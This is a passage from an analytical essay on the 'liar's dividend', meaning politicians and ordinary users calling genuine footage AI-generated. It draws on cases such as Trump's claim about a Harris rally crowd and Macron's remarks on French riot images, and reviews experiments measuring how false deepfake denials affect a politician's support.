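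The best evidence that bias exists apart from starting beliefs comes from an experiment without any footage. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, first found each participant's median belief about a factual matter, such as crime or immigration. This was the figure that the participant thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. A source then told participants that their figure was too high or too low, and they judged whether the source was truthful. Participants considered both messages equally likely, so if they had only followed Bayes' rule, neither message would have changed how much they trusted the source.

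Politics still swayed Thaler's participants, on subjects that also included climate change, racial discrimination and gun laws. Their starting beliefs can't explain this, because the design cancels out each person's. The result is good evidence that people trust messages partly because they like them. It doesn't show how much of the gap over the Obama clip comes from that habit, because the participants judged statements about statistics, not faces or voices.

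### Saying "fake" without believing it

Some people who call a clip fake may believe it's genuine but say otherwise to support their side. Participants in an ordinary survey lose nothing by giving the answer that helps their party, and someone replying to a post on X may be performing for friends.

More charitably, Nieman Lab suggests that when researchers ask partisans whether a clip is real, some may instead answer whether it is fair. A Democrat watching Trump urge caution about COVID-19 might accept that he gave the speech but still feel that it misrepresents the months when he played down the danger. People had long used "fake news" to mean both fabricated and unfair coverage, and a survey with only two answer choices doesn't let her distinguish them.

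Comments are even harder to interpret. PsyPost's *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* notes that a study of replies to AI images couldn't establish how many people were sincere rather than ironic. The same uncertainty applies to the comments from Sudan. But cheering alone can't easily explain Barari and colleagues' results, because someone who calls every damaging clip fake out of loyalty would also call the deepfakes fake, and would be right about them.

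These explanations call for different responses. Someone who doubted the clip only because they thought it was unlikely to be real should change their mind when the original file or a second camera angle turns up. Someone who judges footage more strictly when it hurts their side will look for faults in the second angle too. Someone who called the clip fake to support their side already knows it is real, so more proof won't help.

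### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could separate bias, prior beliefs and cheering by varying when viewers learn whose side a clip hurts and whether they are paid for a correct answer. The idea of varying the timing comes from *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025). Under Bayes' rule, the order in which people receive evidence makes no difference to their conclusion. But if one piece of information gives people a motive to resist the next, the order can matter. Little and Nunnari applied this idea to real endorsements of ballot propositions, varying the endorsers' party and when participants learned about the endorsements.

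To test this with footage, researchers would need embarrassing clips of obscure state legislators from both parties, some genuine and some deepfakes, that no participant had seen before. Half of the participants would learn the legislator's party before watching, and the other half only afterwards. Viewers who don't know the party have no side to protect while they look for flaws, so this design would manipulate the motive itself, which Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* requires of a proper test.

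After the clip ended, half of each group would learn that they could earn a substantial sum for judging it correctly. The offer has to come after the clip because an earlier one might make people watch more carefully, and the researchers then couldn't tell whether the money had reduced cheering or bias. The gap between the parties' answers should change differently under each explanation.

| If the gap comes from | Learning the party only after watching | Payment for a correct answer |
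|---|---|---|
| Bias in weighing the clip | The gap shrinks | Little change |
| Different prior beliefs | No change | No change |
| Cheering | No change | The gap shrinks |

The main weakness is that people can reinterpret what they remember. A Democrat who learns afterwards that the legislator is a Democrat may then recall that the lips looked wrong. The researchers could limit this by having everyone write down any signs of fakery right after the clip, before telling them the legislator's party. They could then count the faults viewers found in clips from each side, much as Taber and Lodge counted their students' criticisms.

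The causes probably operate together, and the experiment could estimate the size of each. Suppose the parties were 30 points apart, as they were over the Obama clip, when participants knew the party from the start and were not paid. If payment cut the gap by 5 points and disclosing the party later cut it by another 10, the remaining 15 points would mostly reflect what people believed about the two parties before watching.

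## How genuine footage gets called AI

Some viewers decide on their own that a genuine clip is AI-generated, while others repeat what a politician has told them. People make this claim for at least four purposes, depending on who makes it first and what that person wants.

| Purpose | Who speaks first | What they call AI-generated | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | A politician | Evidence against himself | Trump on a video of a White House window, 2025 |
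| Attack | A politician | An opponent's evidence | Trump on a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally, 2024 |
| General doubt | An official | Images he doesn't identify | Emmanuel Macron on riots in France, 2026 |
| Claims by users | Ordinary people online | Any footage they find suspicious | A video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a café, 2026 |

### Denying evidence against oneself

In early September 2025, a video of somebody throwing a bag out of an upstairs White House window spread online. Trump's staff accepted that the video was genuine, telling reporters that a contractor had been doing maintenance while the president was away. But Trump said it was probably AI-generated, arguing that the windows were sealed and bulletproof. He then said that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

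That remark comes close to describing the liar's dividend, but it doesn't prove that Trump was lying about the bag, since he wasn't in the video and hadn't seen the bag fall. The Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol had less excuse when he called a leaked recording of his own conversation AI-generated, because he knew whether he had said what was on it.

Denials of this kind are often hedged. *«Είναι AI»* (Βλαχάκης, 2026), an article on a Greek technology site, describes one that Tesla's lawyers tried in a 2023 court case over a fatal crash. The evidence included remarks that Elon Musk had made on stage in 2016, which had been on YouTube for years. The lawyers said only that the recording might be fake, because Musk is famous and therefore a frequent target of deepfakes. If courts accepted that argument, the most famous people would be the hardest to hold to their recorded words. The judge found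 the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath.

Her order got around the hedge because Musk would have to say whether he remembered making the remarks and could be penalized for lying. Reporters can ask a politician the same question, but they can't make him answer.

### Attacking an opponent's evidence

On 7 August 2024 Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, arrived by plane for a rally at an aircraft hangar in Detroit. Her campaign said 15,000 people attended. The following Sunday Donald Trump falsely claimed on Truth Social that nobody had been at the plane, and that Harris had "A.I.'d" a photograph to show a crowd that didn't exist. NPR's *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally* (2024) notes that one of its reporters saw the crowd, and that attendees and news organisations recorded it from many angles. The Harris campaign said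 that a staff member took the disputed photograph and that nobody had altered it with AI.

Trump's post rejected evidence of Harris's popularity and also accused her of cheating, so anyone who believed him had a reason to think less of her when they saw a large crowd.

Users then searched the photograph for proof, and some pointed to distorted hands, a well-known flaw of older AI images. Hany Farid, a professor and image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained that the distortion came from a low-resolution copy circulating online. Shrinking and compressing a photograph discards fine detail, so a hand only a few pixels wide can lose the gaps between its fingers. Farid agreed that the photograph looked unusual, but attributed this to lighting and compression.

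Trump offered as a different proof the lack of a crowd reflected in the plane's shiny surface. But a curved surface makes reflected objects look smaller, and which objects appear in it depends on the camera's position. People standing some way back from the plane may not be visible in it at all.

Farid also ran the photograph through two computer models that look for traces of AI generation or manipulation, and found none. This is useful but not conclusive evidence, because such models miss some fakes. If each model missed a third of fakes, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss one fake in nine. The other recordings are much stronger evidence, because to invent the crowd, the campaign would have had to fake the pictures taken by everyone else at the hangar, including journalists who had no reason to help.

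Trump's supporters had some reason to distrust the Harris campaign about crowds. That same month, the campaign had posted pictures comparing one of her rallies in Atlanta with one of his at the same venue, but the picture of his rally was taken before the hall had filled. The photographs were real but misleading, and critics could have correctly said so without alleging the use of AI.

Three days after his post, a reporter asked Trump why he had made a claim that had since been disproved. "Well I can't say what was there, who was there," he replied, and went on to praise the size of his own crowds. After first stating as fact that nobody was at the plane, he now suggested that he couldn't know, without defending or withdrawing the accusation.

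Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sides with the Democrats, thought the post was preparation for disputing an election defeat. He argued that if Trump could convince supporters that thousands of people at a televised rally did not exist, he could easily convince them that the election returns from Pennsylvania and Michigan were fraudulent. Trump won that November, so Sanders's prediction was never tested.

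Sanders's argument also depends on the smaller falsehood making people readier to believe the larger one. Mert Bayar, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, suggested to NPR that the influence may run the other way, since the claim about the crowd probably appealed to people who already believed that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election. In that case the post did little to create distrust, though it may have helped sustain it. Mike Caulfield, who studies how rumours spread, similarly wrote in his newsletter that most misinformation is a "service" that helps people keep their beliefs when the evidence is against them. Harris had recently entered the race and was doing well, and many of Trump's supporters wanted a reason to think he was still ahead.

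### Casting doubt without naming an item

On 17 October 2026, protests in France over living costs and conditions in schools turned into rioting and looting. Trump blamed migrants. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said France had succumbed to an invasion by radical Islamists. French President Emmanuel Macron answered both men four days later while visiting Qatar. According to AFPBB News' *マクロン氏、仏暴動を自らの選挙運動に利用する外国首脳を非難* (2026), a report from the Japanese service of the news agency AFP, he complained about leaders in the region and across the Atlantic who were campaigning at France's expense.

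Macron also said, "We've seen AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France." He accused some leaders of "naively" repeating AI-generated content, which implies they were fooled. The Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), notes that he didn't specify which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

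Plenty of false material had in fact circulated, though only some of it came from AI.

| What posts claimed to show | What it was |
|---|---|
| Migrants hanging flags on the Eiffel Tower | AI-generated video |
| An elderly couple whom rioters had robbed and stripped to their underwear | AI-generated picture |
| Paris on fire, seen from the air | AI-generated picture |
| Police dragging away a protester in a Pink Panther costume | AI-altered photograph of police carrying a man away before a football match in 2025 |
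| Looters emptying a French sports shop | Real video from Los Angeles, 2023 |
| People selling looted goods in the street | Real video of street vendors in Madrid, posted five days before the riots |
| Protesters storming the Paris stock exchange | Real video of a protest over pensions, 2023 |

The Eiffel Tower video passed six million views on X. Lee and Summers noted in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* that the people on the top platform were far too large, and Meta's identification tool found AI signatures in the file. Activists had unfurled a smaller Palestinian flag on the tower in May, which may have made the video easier to believe.

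Summers, in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, traces the picture of the couple to an Israeli account that posted it on the day of the riots and flagged it as AI content. The director of the news site behind the account told the BBC that her team had made it with ChatGPT. Other users reposted it without the flag, and an Australian man who believed it was real told his followers that the scene was humiliating for the couple and for Western civilisation. The Paris prosecutor's office had received no report of such an attack.

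Many of the Pink Panther pictures came from an Instagram account that puts cartoon characters into imaginary riots. Full Fact's *Viral imagery of Pink Panther protester in France is AI-generated* (2026) found invisible watermarks and garbled text in the pictures. But a Chinese state radio report, *真相来了 |“粉红豹”现身法国骚乱现场？* (李, 2026), relays a finding by the BBC's verification unit that real protesters had marched dressed as Captain America and Superman. Someone who had just learned that the Pink Panther was fake could easily have dismissed a genuine picture of Captain America.

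The riots were real. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) cites Reuters for clashes and fires, and *Le Monde* for livestreamed violence and looting. Footage of people throwing stones at police vehicles drew millions of views.

Macron was therefore right that AI images of invented scenes had spread. He didn't call any particular genuine clip fake, so his remark wasn't a false claim of fakery. But it couldn't help someone who had watched both the stone-throwing and the Eiffel Tower video tell which was real. His supporters could take it to mean that the stone-throwing was fake, and his opponents could accuse him of denying that the stone-throwing took place. His remark resembles the general warnings that Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested, which made people doubt real political videos too.

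Popular AI proposes that an official who calls images fake should name the clip, give a check that others can repeat, and correct the claim if it proves wrong. Doing all three would be hard for somebody answering reporters on a foreign trip, but Macron could easily have named a clip. Two days earlier, Loupia (2026), in *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées*, had identified the Pink Panther as an AI creation. She also reported that French elected officials and a police union had shared fabricated or retouched images without checking them, so the problem wasn't confined to foreign leaders.

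Naming examples would also have exposed a gap in Macron's argument. He went directly from AI images to calling it completely false that hordes of migrants and Islamists had invaded France. The Associated Press likewise described Trump's claims about Muslim migrants as unsubstantiated. But neither man's statement depends on the picture of the elderly couple, and showing that the picture is fake doesn't establish who took part in the riots. Genuine footage of violence also rarely shows who the rioters are or why they came.

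Repeated vague warnings may also wear people out. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that constant vigilance becomes tiring and people may start to assume content is fake until someone proves it's real.

### Claims that start with ordinary users

Footage of Netanyahu himself was falsely called fake earlier in 2026, during the war with Iran. According to Βλαχάκης, the claim started with a press conference where a trick of the light on Netanyahu's palm looked like a sixth finger. Rumours spread that he was dead. A few days later he posted a video from a café to refute them, and held up both hands so viewers could count his fingers.

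The café video was genuine, but many users replied that it was AI too. Some asked why his cup stayed full after he took a large sip. Others compared his ears with those in older photographs. Detection tools gave conflicting results, and one rated the video "96.9% AI", which gave doubters a precise-looking number to quote.

None of these clues was strong evidence that the footage was fake. A man drinking for the camera may swallow very little, and ears look different when the angle, lens or lighting changes. An extra finger was once a good clue and sometimes still is. The fake picture of the rescued American airman seemed to show one. But newer generators make that mistake less often, and a shadow or a blurred frame can make a real hand appear to have an extra finger.

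The length of the footage matters too. Suppose that something looks odd in only one second of genuine video out of every 400. A ten-minute press conference has 600 seconds, so the chance of at least one odd moment is

1 − (399/400)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

A one-minute clip has about a 14% chance of containing an odd-looking frame. The rate behind this figure is invented, and real oddities tend to come in clusters, but the calculation shows why a long, authentic recording will often contain something suspicious. When thousands of people search the same recording, only one of them has to find the odd moment and post it. People who see the post see only the strange frame, without the thousands of ordinary ones around it.

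Netanyahu's reply addressed the claim about his finger, but anyone who believed that his office had faked one video had no reason to trust a second from the same source. The café scene also gave them new details to inspect, including the cup and his ears. Recordings by people who don't answer to him would be better evidence, as the pictures taken by attendees and journalists were in Detroit, but someone who is sure that Netanyahu is dead could suspect those recordings too.

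Most of the doubters were probably sincere, like the users who dismissed the genuine Pretti clip. Some may have wanted Netanyahu dead, and others probably enjoyed hunting for clues.

### Real events in AI-altered pictures

In the cases so far, the footage was either genuine or fake. Disputes become more confusing when someone uses AI to alter a picture of a real event, because a critic can correctly say the picture was altered and listeners can still draw a false conclusion about the event.

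The enhanced picture of Alex Pretti's death that Senator Durbin displayed shows how this can happen. Enhancement software can't recover detail that the camera never recorded, so it fills the gaps with detail that is likely given its training images. A dark smudge in a man's hand could be a phone or a gun, and the software has to draw something. The invented detail may concern what people are arguing about, as it did when some users mistook Pretti's phone for a weapon.

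A critic who says that the picture is AI-generated is correct. But this doesn't mean that the shooting was invented or that nobody can know what happened, because the evidence for the shooting came from the bystanders' videos. Someone who has seen those videos has no reason to think differently about the shooting after learning that software altered one frame.

Suppose somebody who has seen only the enhanced picture initially thought there was a 50% chance that agents had surrounded Pretti before shooting him, and the picture raised this to 80%. When she learns that the picture was altered, she should go back to about 50%, because she has lost a piece of evidence but hasn't gained any against the event. Dropping to 20% would be reasonable only if the fake suggested that no real footage existed. An enhanced picture suggests that real footage does exist, because somebody needed a real frame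 to enhance.

Critics can prevent some of the confusion by saying what is real as well as what is fake, as in "AI has altered this picture of a real shooting, and here is the original video." To do this, they need the original. When the White House posted its doctored photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears, Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had already shared an unaltered version. People could compare the two and see that the arrest was real but the tears were fake. Mother Jones judges that the alteration would otherwise have been hard to spot.

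People can also use a fake to dismiss a real event, as they did with AI pictures showing Ilhan Omar with her attacker. Less than a day before the pictures appeared, Trump had falsely suggested that she staged the attack. Somebody made one of the pictures by taking a photograph of the man with another woman and replacing her with Omar.

Another of the Omar pictures carried the watermark of an account on X that makes fake photographs to expose the people who fall for them. Whoever runs the account may have wanted only to embarrass gullible users, but the picture ended up in a collection that others were using to deny a real assault. Exposing one fake doesn't necessarily discredit the rest. One commenter on Ted Howze's post thought the first picture was fake, because Omar was wearing the same sweater, but added that "the others might be real".

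## What a politician gains by calling real evidence fake

Donald Trump won the 2024 election after claiming that Kamala Harris had faked a crowd, but nobody knows whether the claim won him any votes, because the same campaign can't be observed without it. Researchers avoid this problem by running experiments in which they show randomly chosen groups the same scandal, vary the politician's reply, and compare how much each group supports him afterwards. The liar's dividend is the extra support he has after a false denial, compared with another reply.

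Most of the evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

### Two forms of denial

Schiff and colleagues modelled their false denials on real statements by politicians. One form, informational uncertainty, is the claim that nobody can know what is real any more. In 2017 Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012" and asking for patience. Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days".

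In the other form, oppositional rallying, the politician blames opponents or the media and calls on supporters for backing. Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, did this in 2017 over recordings in which he insulted women and Black people. He called them "phony, engineered tapes" and accused his opponents of using them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Experts confirmed that the tapes were genuine.

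A politician can switch between the two. Trump went from rallying to uncertainty within three days over the crowd in Detroit.

In *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, Williamson quotes the statements participants read. In the uncertainty version, the politician said "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". In the rallying version, he said that his opponents "would say anything to hurt me" and that his supporters "know who's really on their side". In both versions he also called the story false and misleading. The researchers avoided the phrase "fake news" because it had proved polarizing in a pilot study. When the scandal was on video, the politician called the video a deepfake.

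Schiff and colleagues expected uncertainty to sway independents, who have less reason to take a side and may want to know what happened. They expected rallying to sway the politician's own party by giving its members an excuse to keep supporting him, but thought it might well annoy everyone else.

### How the experiments worked

Each participant learned about a real scandal in which a politician made an offensive or embarrassing remark. The *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* names the four politicians as Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. None of them held office or was running for it, because the researchers didn't want to influence a real election. A computer picked the scandal at random, regardless of the participant's party. The researchers made up the politicians' replies and told participants so at the end.

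| Study | Date | People | Scandal shown as | Replies compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |
| 2 | May 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence, uncertainty, uncertainty plus a fact-check; then silence and rallying with another scandal |
| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Apology, plain denial, uncertainty |
| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |
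| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |

The videos lasted about ten seconds, and the text versions were transcripts of them. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they would support the politician, defend him against critics, vote for him and donate to him. The researchers combined the four answers into an index and reported differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary.

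### Written scandals

Both denials worked against written scandals. Pooling Studies 1, 2, 4 and 5, Schiff and colleagues found that the uncertainty denial raised support by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the rallying denial raised it by 0.21. Seven of the eight separate comparisons were statistically significant. These effects are medium-sized by the conventions of political psychology, which is large for a reply that takes a few seconds to read. In Study 1, the largest rise in the average answer to any one question was 0.26 points out of 5.

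In Study 1, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read either denial. In Study 4, which repeated the design, the figures were 58% with no reply and about 49% with a denial.

A politician can lose opponents without gaining supporters, though. The supplement breaks down all the answers by party, as shown here for Study 4, which had the most attentive participants. People who answered "neither" make up the rest.

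| Written scandal, Study 4 | Silence | Uncertainty | Rallying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-partisans | 23% would support him, 33% would not | 40%, 21% | 36%, 16% |
| Independents | 11%, 58% | 13%, 46% | 14%, 47% |
| Out-partisans | 3%, 87% | 6%, 82% | 4%, 86% |

The denials won back a good number of people in the politician's own party. Independents mostly moved from opposing him to having no view. Supporters of the other party hardly changed sides, but they opposed him less strongly. The share of them who strongly refused to support him fell from 72% to between 55% and 59%. In Studies 1 and 5, the share willing to support him either fell or rose by less than a percentage point.

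Schiff and colleagues stress that the gains reached across parties. On their index, rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among co-partisans and 0.17 among out-partisans. But an out-partisan who goes from strongly opposing a politician to merely opposing him will still vote for someone else. The researchers also say that co-partisans moved on average from a neutral position to support, which is generous, since the average co-partisan answer in Study 4 went from 2.84 to 3.22, where 3 is neutral.

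More surprisingly, a politician who falsely accused his opponents of smearing him faced no backlash from their voters. He can therefore use the reply that works best with his own side without losing support on the other, at least if nobody answers him.

### Scandals on video

Studies 1 and 4 each tested both denials against video. Of these four tests, only rallying in Study 4 produced a significant gain, of 0.14 standard deviations. Telling people that nobody can know what's true did not measurably help a politician they had just watched making the remark.

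The exception is unlikely to be luck. When the researchers left the question about donations out of the index, the gain was 0.149, almost three times its standard error of 0.052. More participants knew about deepfakes by Study 4, when only 8% had never heard of software that makes fake videos, down from 22% in Study 1. Study 4 also took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been strong, and used a different survey company whose participants paid closer attention. Schiff and colleagues can't tell which of these differences mattered.

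The gap between text and video may be due partly to the denials themselves, and not only to the power of video. A politician denying a written story only had to say it was false, while one denying a video had to say that somebody had made a deepfake of him, which is a bigger accusation and easier to doubt. He would face the same difficulty outside an experiment, so the comparison is realistic, but it can't show how much people trusted the footage itself.

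Whatever the reason, a result from 2021 or 2022 is a weak guide to 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as the probability that a genuine recording is fake, judged from what the audience knows. A denial therefore becomes more credible as people come to believe that fakes are more common. Suppose a detection tool passes 95% of genuine clips and 30% of fakes, and it passes a clip that embarrasses a senator. If viewers think 5% of such clips are fake, they should put the chance that this one is fake at under 2%. If they think 40% are fake, they should put it at about 17%.

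This model explains why the same lie might fail in 2021 and succeed later. But it measures only how easily a recording can be denied, and a politician can gain support from people whose beliefs about the recording haven't changed.

### Whether people believed the denials

The evidence is mixed on whether the dividend arises because denials make people doubt the scandal and so forgive the politician. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, the denials had no significant effect on belief in the scandal. However, those studies asked people whether they believed "the story about the politician", and people who had just read his denial might have been unsure whether this meant the scandal or the denial.

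In Study 5, the researchers instead asked whether the politician "really said" the words. When he stayed silent, 44% thought he had, compared with 36% after the uncertainty reply and 35% after the rallying reply. Most of those who stopped believing it moved to the middle of the scale, so the denials more often left people unsure than convinced he hadn't said it. Rallying lowered belief as much as uncertainty did, though the researchers had expected it to work mainly through loyalty.

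People who believed the denial in Study 5 also supported the politician more, with a correlation of 0.39. This doesn't show that belief caused the support, because people who already liked him would be more willing to believe him. In Study 2, the researchers asked participants whether the denial had affected their support. Of those who believed it, 42% said it had, compared with 8% of those who didn't. Oddly, people who believed the denial were just as likely as others to say they believed the scandal. Some may have misread a question, and some may not have minded holding both views.

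Support can also rise for reasons unrelated to the facts. Schiff and colleagues suggest a politician who attacks a story may look willing to stand up to the press. A loyal voter may also want something to say when friends bring up the scandal.

None of the four studies that compared denial with silence found any effect on trust in the media. The researchers had expected trust to fall, but it had little room to do so, since only 23–33% of those who saw no denial said they trusted the media.

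### Denial, apology and the word "misinformation"

Perhaps any reply would have helped, since a politician who says nothing may look guilty. In Study 3, Schiff and colleagues compared the uncertainty reply with an apology based on one Murtha had made, and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation.

| Compared with an apology | Support | Belief in the scandal | Trust in the media |
|---|---|---|---|
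| Uncertainty | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Plain denial | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.25 | −0.09 |

The politician who lied did slightly better than the one who apologised. The differences in belief were larger because an apology confirms that the remark was real. It also confirms that reporters got the story right, which may be why trust in the media was higher after an apology than after either denial.

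The comparison between the two denials matters more for Chesney and Citron's theory. If the theory is right, a politician who brings up misinformation should get more support than one who just says "I didn't say it". The difference was 0.06 standard deviations and wasn't significant (*p* = 0.167). Judging by that *p*-value, the true difference could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.14.

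Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may also work better than they used to, because listeners who have heard about deepfakes can suspect a fake without the politician suggesting it. Testing this would require a similar experiment from before people worried about fake media. So the five studies are good evidence that denying a scandal reported in writing helps a politician, but much weaker evidence that it helps because people know about fakes.

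### A German experiment with video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was premature to conclude that denials fail against video. Participants in the American experiments had found half of the clips somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have come across before. So in early 2024 the researchers showed German-speaking participants clips of American politicians they were unlikely to know.

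One clip showed Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, and the other showed Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Both clips were genuine, and in both the politician slurred words and paused while speaking. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement calling the video a deepfake, which used the uncertainty form of denial. After the researchers dropped careless answers, 182 participants remained, most of them students, with an average age of 30.

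Participants rated the politician's leadership on a scale from 1 to 7. Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology; Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. The average difference was 1.22 points, which is about one standard deviation and roughly ten times the gap between the uncertainty reply and the apology in Study 3.

The claim also made people more suspicious of the video. On a scale where 7 meant technically manipulated and 4 meant undecided, Phelan's clip averaged 5.21 after the claim and Comey's averaged 4.12. Phelan's clip averaged 4.09 even after he apologised, so many people were unsure about footage he had just accepted as real. As in the American studies, the claim had no significant effect on trust in the media.

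Grohmann and colleagues estimated how much of the 1.22 points came from people thinking the video was fake. The claim raised suspicion by 0.94 points, and each extra point of suspicion was associated with a 0.22-point higher leadership rating. Multiplying the two gives about 0.20 points, or a sixth of the total. This estimate could be too low, because the researchers measured suspicion with a single question, and rough measures usually make a connection look weaker than it is. It could also be too high if people who thought well of the politician were quicker to suspect the video. But the error would have to be very large for suspicion to account for most of the effect.

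The apology probably explains much of the rest. Someone slurring in a clip might be ill or exhausted rather than drunk, but an apology removes that doubt. After the deepfake claim, both politicians scored close to the middle of the scale, where someone with no opinion of a foreign politician might put them anyway. The apology seems to have lowered the ratings at least as much as the lie raised them, but checking this would require a group that saw no reply, which the experiment didn't have.

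### Why the video results differ

The two teams asked different questions of different people, so one of them needn't be wrong.

| | Schiff and colleagues (video) | Grohmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2021 and November 2022 | Early 2024 |
| Participants | American adults | German-speaking, mostly students |
| Scandal | Offensive remarks | Apparent drunkenness at work |
| Clips | Half somewhat familiar | Chosen to be unfamiliar |
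| Denial compared with | Silence | Apology |
| Outcome | Willingness to support | Perceived leadership |
| Result | One significant gain in four tests | Gain of 1.22 points out of 7 |

If the apology did most of the damage in Germany, a deepfake claim might do no better than silence there either, and the German and American results would agree. But the different comparisons can't be the whole explanation, because apologies did little harm in the American work. Raising uncertainty worked better than silence by 0.17 standard deviations and better than an apology by only 0.10, which suggests that apologising for a written remark was, if anything, slightly better than saying nothing. These figures come from separate samples, so the comparison is rough. An apology for being drunk at work is presumably more damaging, because it admits something that the clip left open and bears directly on whether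 the person can lead.

When the experiments were run and how familiar the clips were could also matter. By early 2024 anyone could make a convincing fake picture in a minute, and the German participants had no memory of the clips to weigh against the denial. They also had no party or vote at stake, and the sample of 182 people was small. An experiment that showed the same unfamiliar clips to American voters, and compared silence, an apology and a deepfake claim as replies, would answer most of these questions. Grohmann and colleagues knew of only one earlier series of experiments, and nobody seems to have published a larger test with video since.

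Researchers have done more work on the reverse case, in which the video is fake and the politician is innocent. According to an abstract hosted by the Social Science Research Council, an experiment with 2,085 people found that fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician. Crude fakes did as much harm as deepfakes, while text-only fakes did no substantial harm. Reading a journalist's fact-check reduced the damage and in some cases removed it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports a newer study in which fact-checks didn't repair all of the damage and clips hurt politicians even when viewers suspected they were fake.

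These experiments fit the American finding that video is hard to discredit and the German finding that what people believe about a clip doesn't always determine what they think of the politician. If a fake video hurts an innocent politician even among viewers who suspect it's fake, a guilty politician who persuades viewers that a genuine video is fake might not fully escape the damage.

### What it costs to get caught

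A politician deciding whether to lie has to think about what happens if the lie fails. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises an essay by Josh Goldstein and Andrew Lohn that looks at the choice from the would-be liar's side and asks what determines his expected gain. The essay was part of a series that CSET ran with the Brennan Center for Justice. The basic calculation is simple. Compared with staying silent, lying pays on average if

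*p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

where *p* is the chance that somebody exposes the lie, *G* is the support he gains if nobody does, and *L* is the support he loses if somebody does. If exposure costs him twice as much as success would bring, he should lie only when the chance of exposure is below one in three.

The chance of being caught depends mostly on who else was there. Anyone at the Detroit rally could contradict Trump, and either of the people recorded with Mubarak Ardol could have confirmed the conversation. A remark that only one aide heard and recorded is much safer to deny, unless the aide is willing to testify.

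A politician caught calling real evidence fake can lose more than the support he hoped to keep. The lie becomes a second scandal, and it may be easier to prove than the original offence was to condemn. He also loses credibility he may need later. If somebody releases an actual deepfake of him the following year, he will have to deny it in the same words he used before, and reporters will remember that he lied. A politician near the end of his career has less reason to worry about this than one who expects to run again.

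Study 2 gives a rough and discouraging estimate of *L*. Some participants read the uncertainty reply followed by a statement, attributed to a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, that the politician "did make the comments as originally reported". Without the fact-check, the reply raised support by 0.077 standard deviations compared with silence. With it, support was 0.012 below silence, practically no difference.

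As Schiff and colleagues note, this is some evidence that fact-checking can eliminate the dividend. But the fact-check only took away what the politician had gained by lying, and didn't leave him noticeably worse off than if he had kept quiet. If *L* is close to zero, the right-hand side of the formula is close to 1, and a politician should lie even when he is almost certain to be caught. The estimate is imprecise enough to allow a loss of about 0.10, in which case he should lie only if the chance of exposure is below about 44%.

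The gain the fact-check removed was also unusually small and only borderline significant, so Study 2 wasn't a hard test of the fact-check. Everyone in that group saw the correction right after the denial, and the politician no longer mattered much to them. According to the supplement, real politicians argue back and may drown out the fact-checkers. It also reports that fewer than 2% of participants clicked on the links they were later given about spotting fake news and deepfakes, so few would probably have looked for a correction themselves.

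Goldstein and Lohn see no single solution. They recommend stronger norms against such lies, technology for verifying where footage came from, and better public discernment. In the formula, stronger norms would raise *L* by making voters and party colleagues punish a liar, verification would raise *p*, and discernment would lower *G*. The result from Study 2 suggests that norms need the most work, because a politician has little reason to tell the truth if a correction brings no penalty.

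### What the experiments leave out

In all of these experiments except the part with the fact-check, participants saw no response to the politician's denial. In a real dispute, his opponent might call him a liar, the reporter might publish the full recording, and a witness might go on television. Each of these would probably shrink the dividend, but his allies would respond too. Schiff and colleagues think the dividend may be larger for a current leader whose party and favoured news outlets repeat the claim together, but they acknowledge that voters know more about current leaders and may be harder to persuade.

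Participants also saw the scandal and the politician's reply almost together and answered at once. Outside an experiment, the denial may come days later, when people's opinions have hardened or when they have forgotten the details and remember only that the politician disputed them. The researchers can't say which is more common, or whether a gain measured after a few minutes would last until an election.

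Participants in these studies also never heard the same politician call evidence a deepfake more than once. Repetition could help him, since people come to accept claims they hear often, but Grohmann and colleagues raise the possibility that after a certain point each new claim reduces his support. Repeated denials by many politicians might also reduce trust in the media, even though a single denial doesn't.

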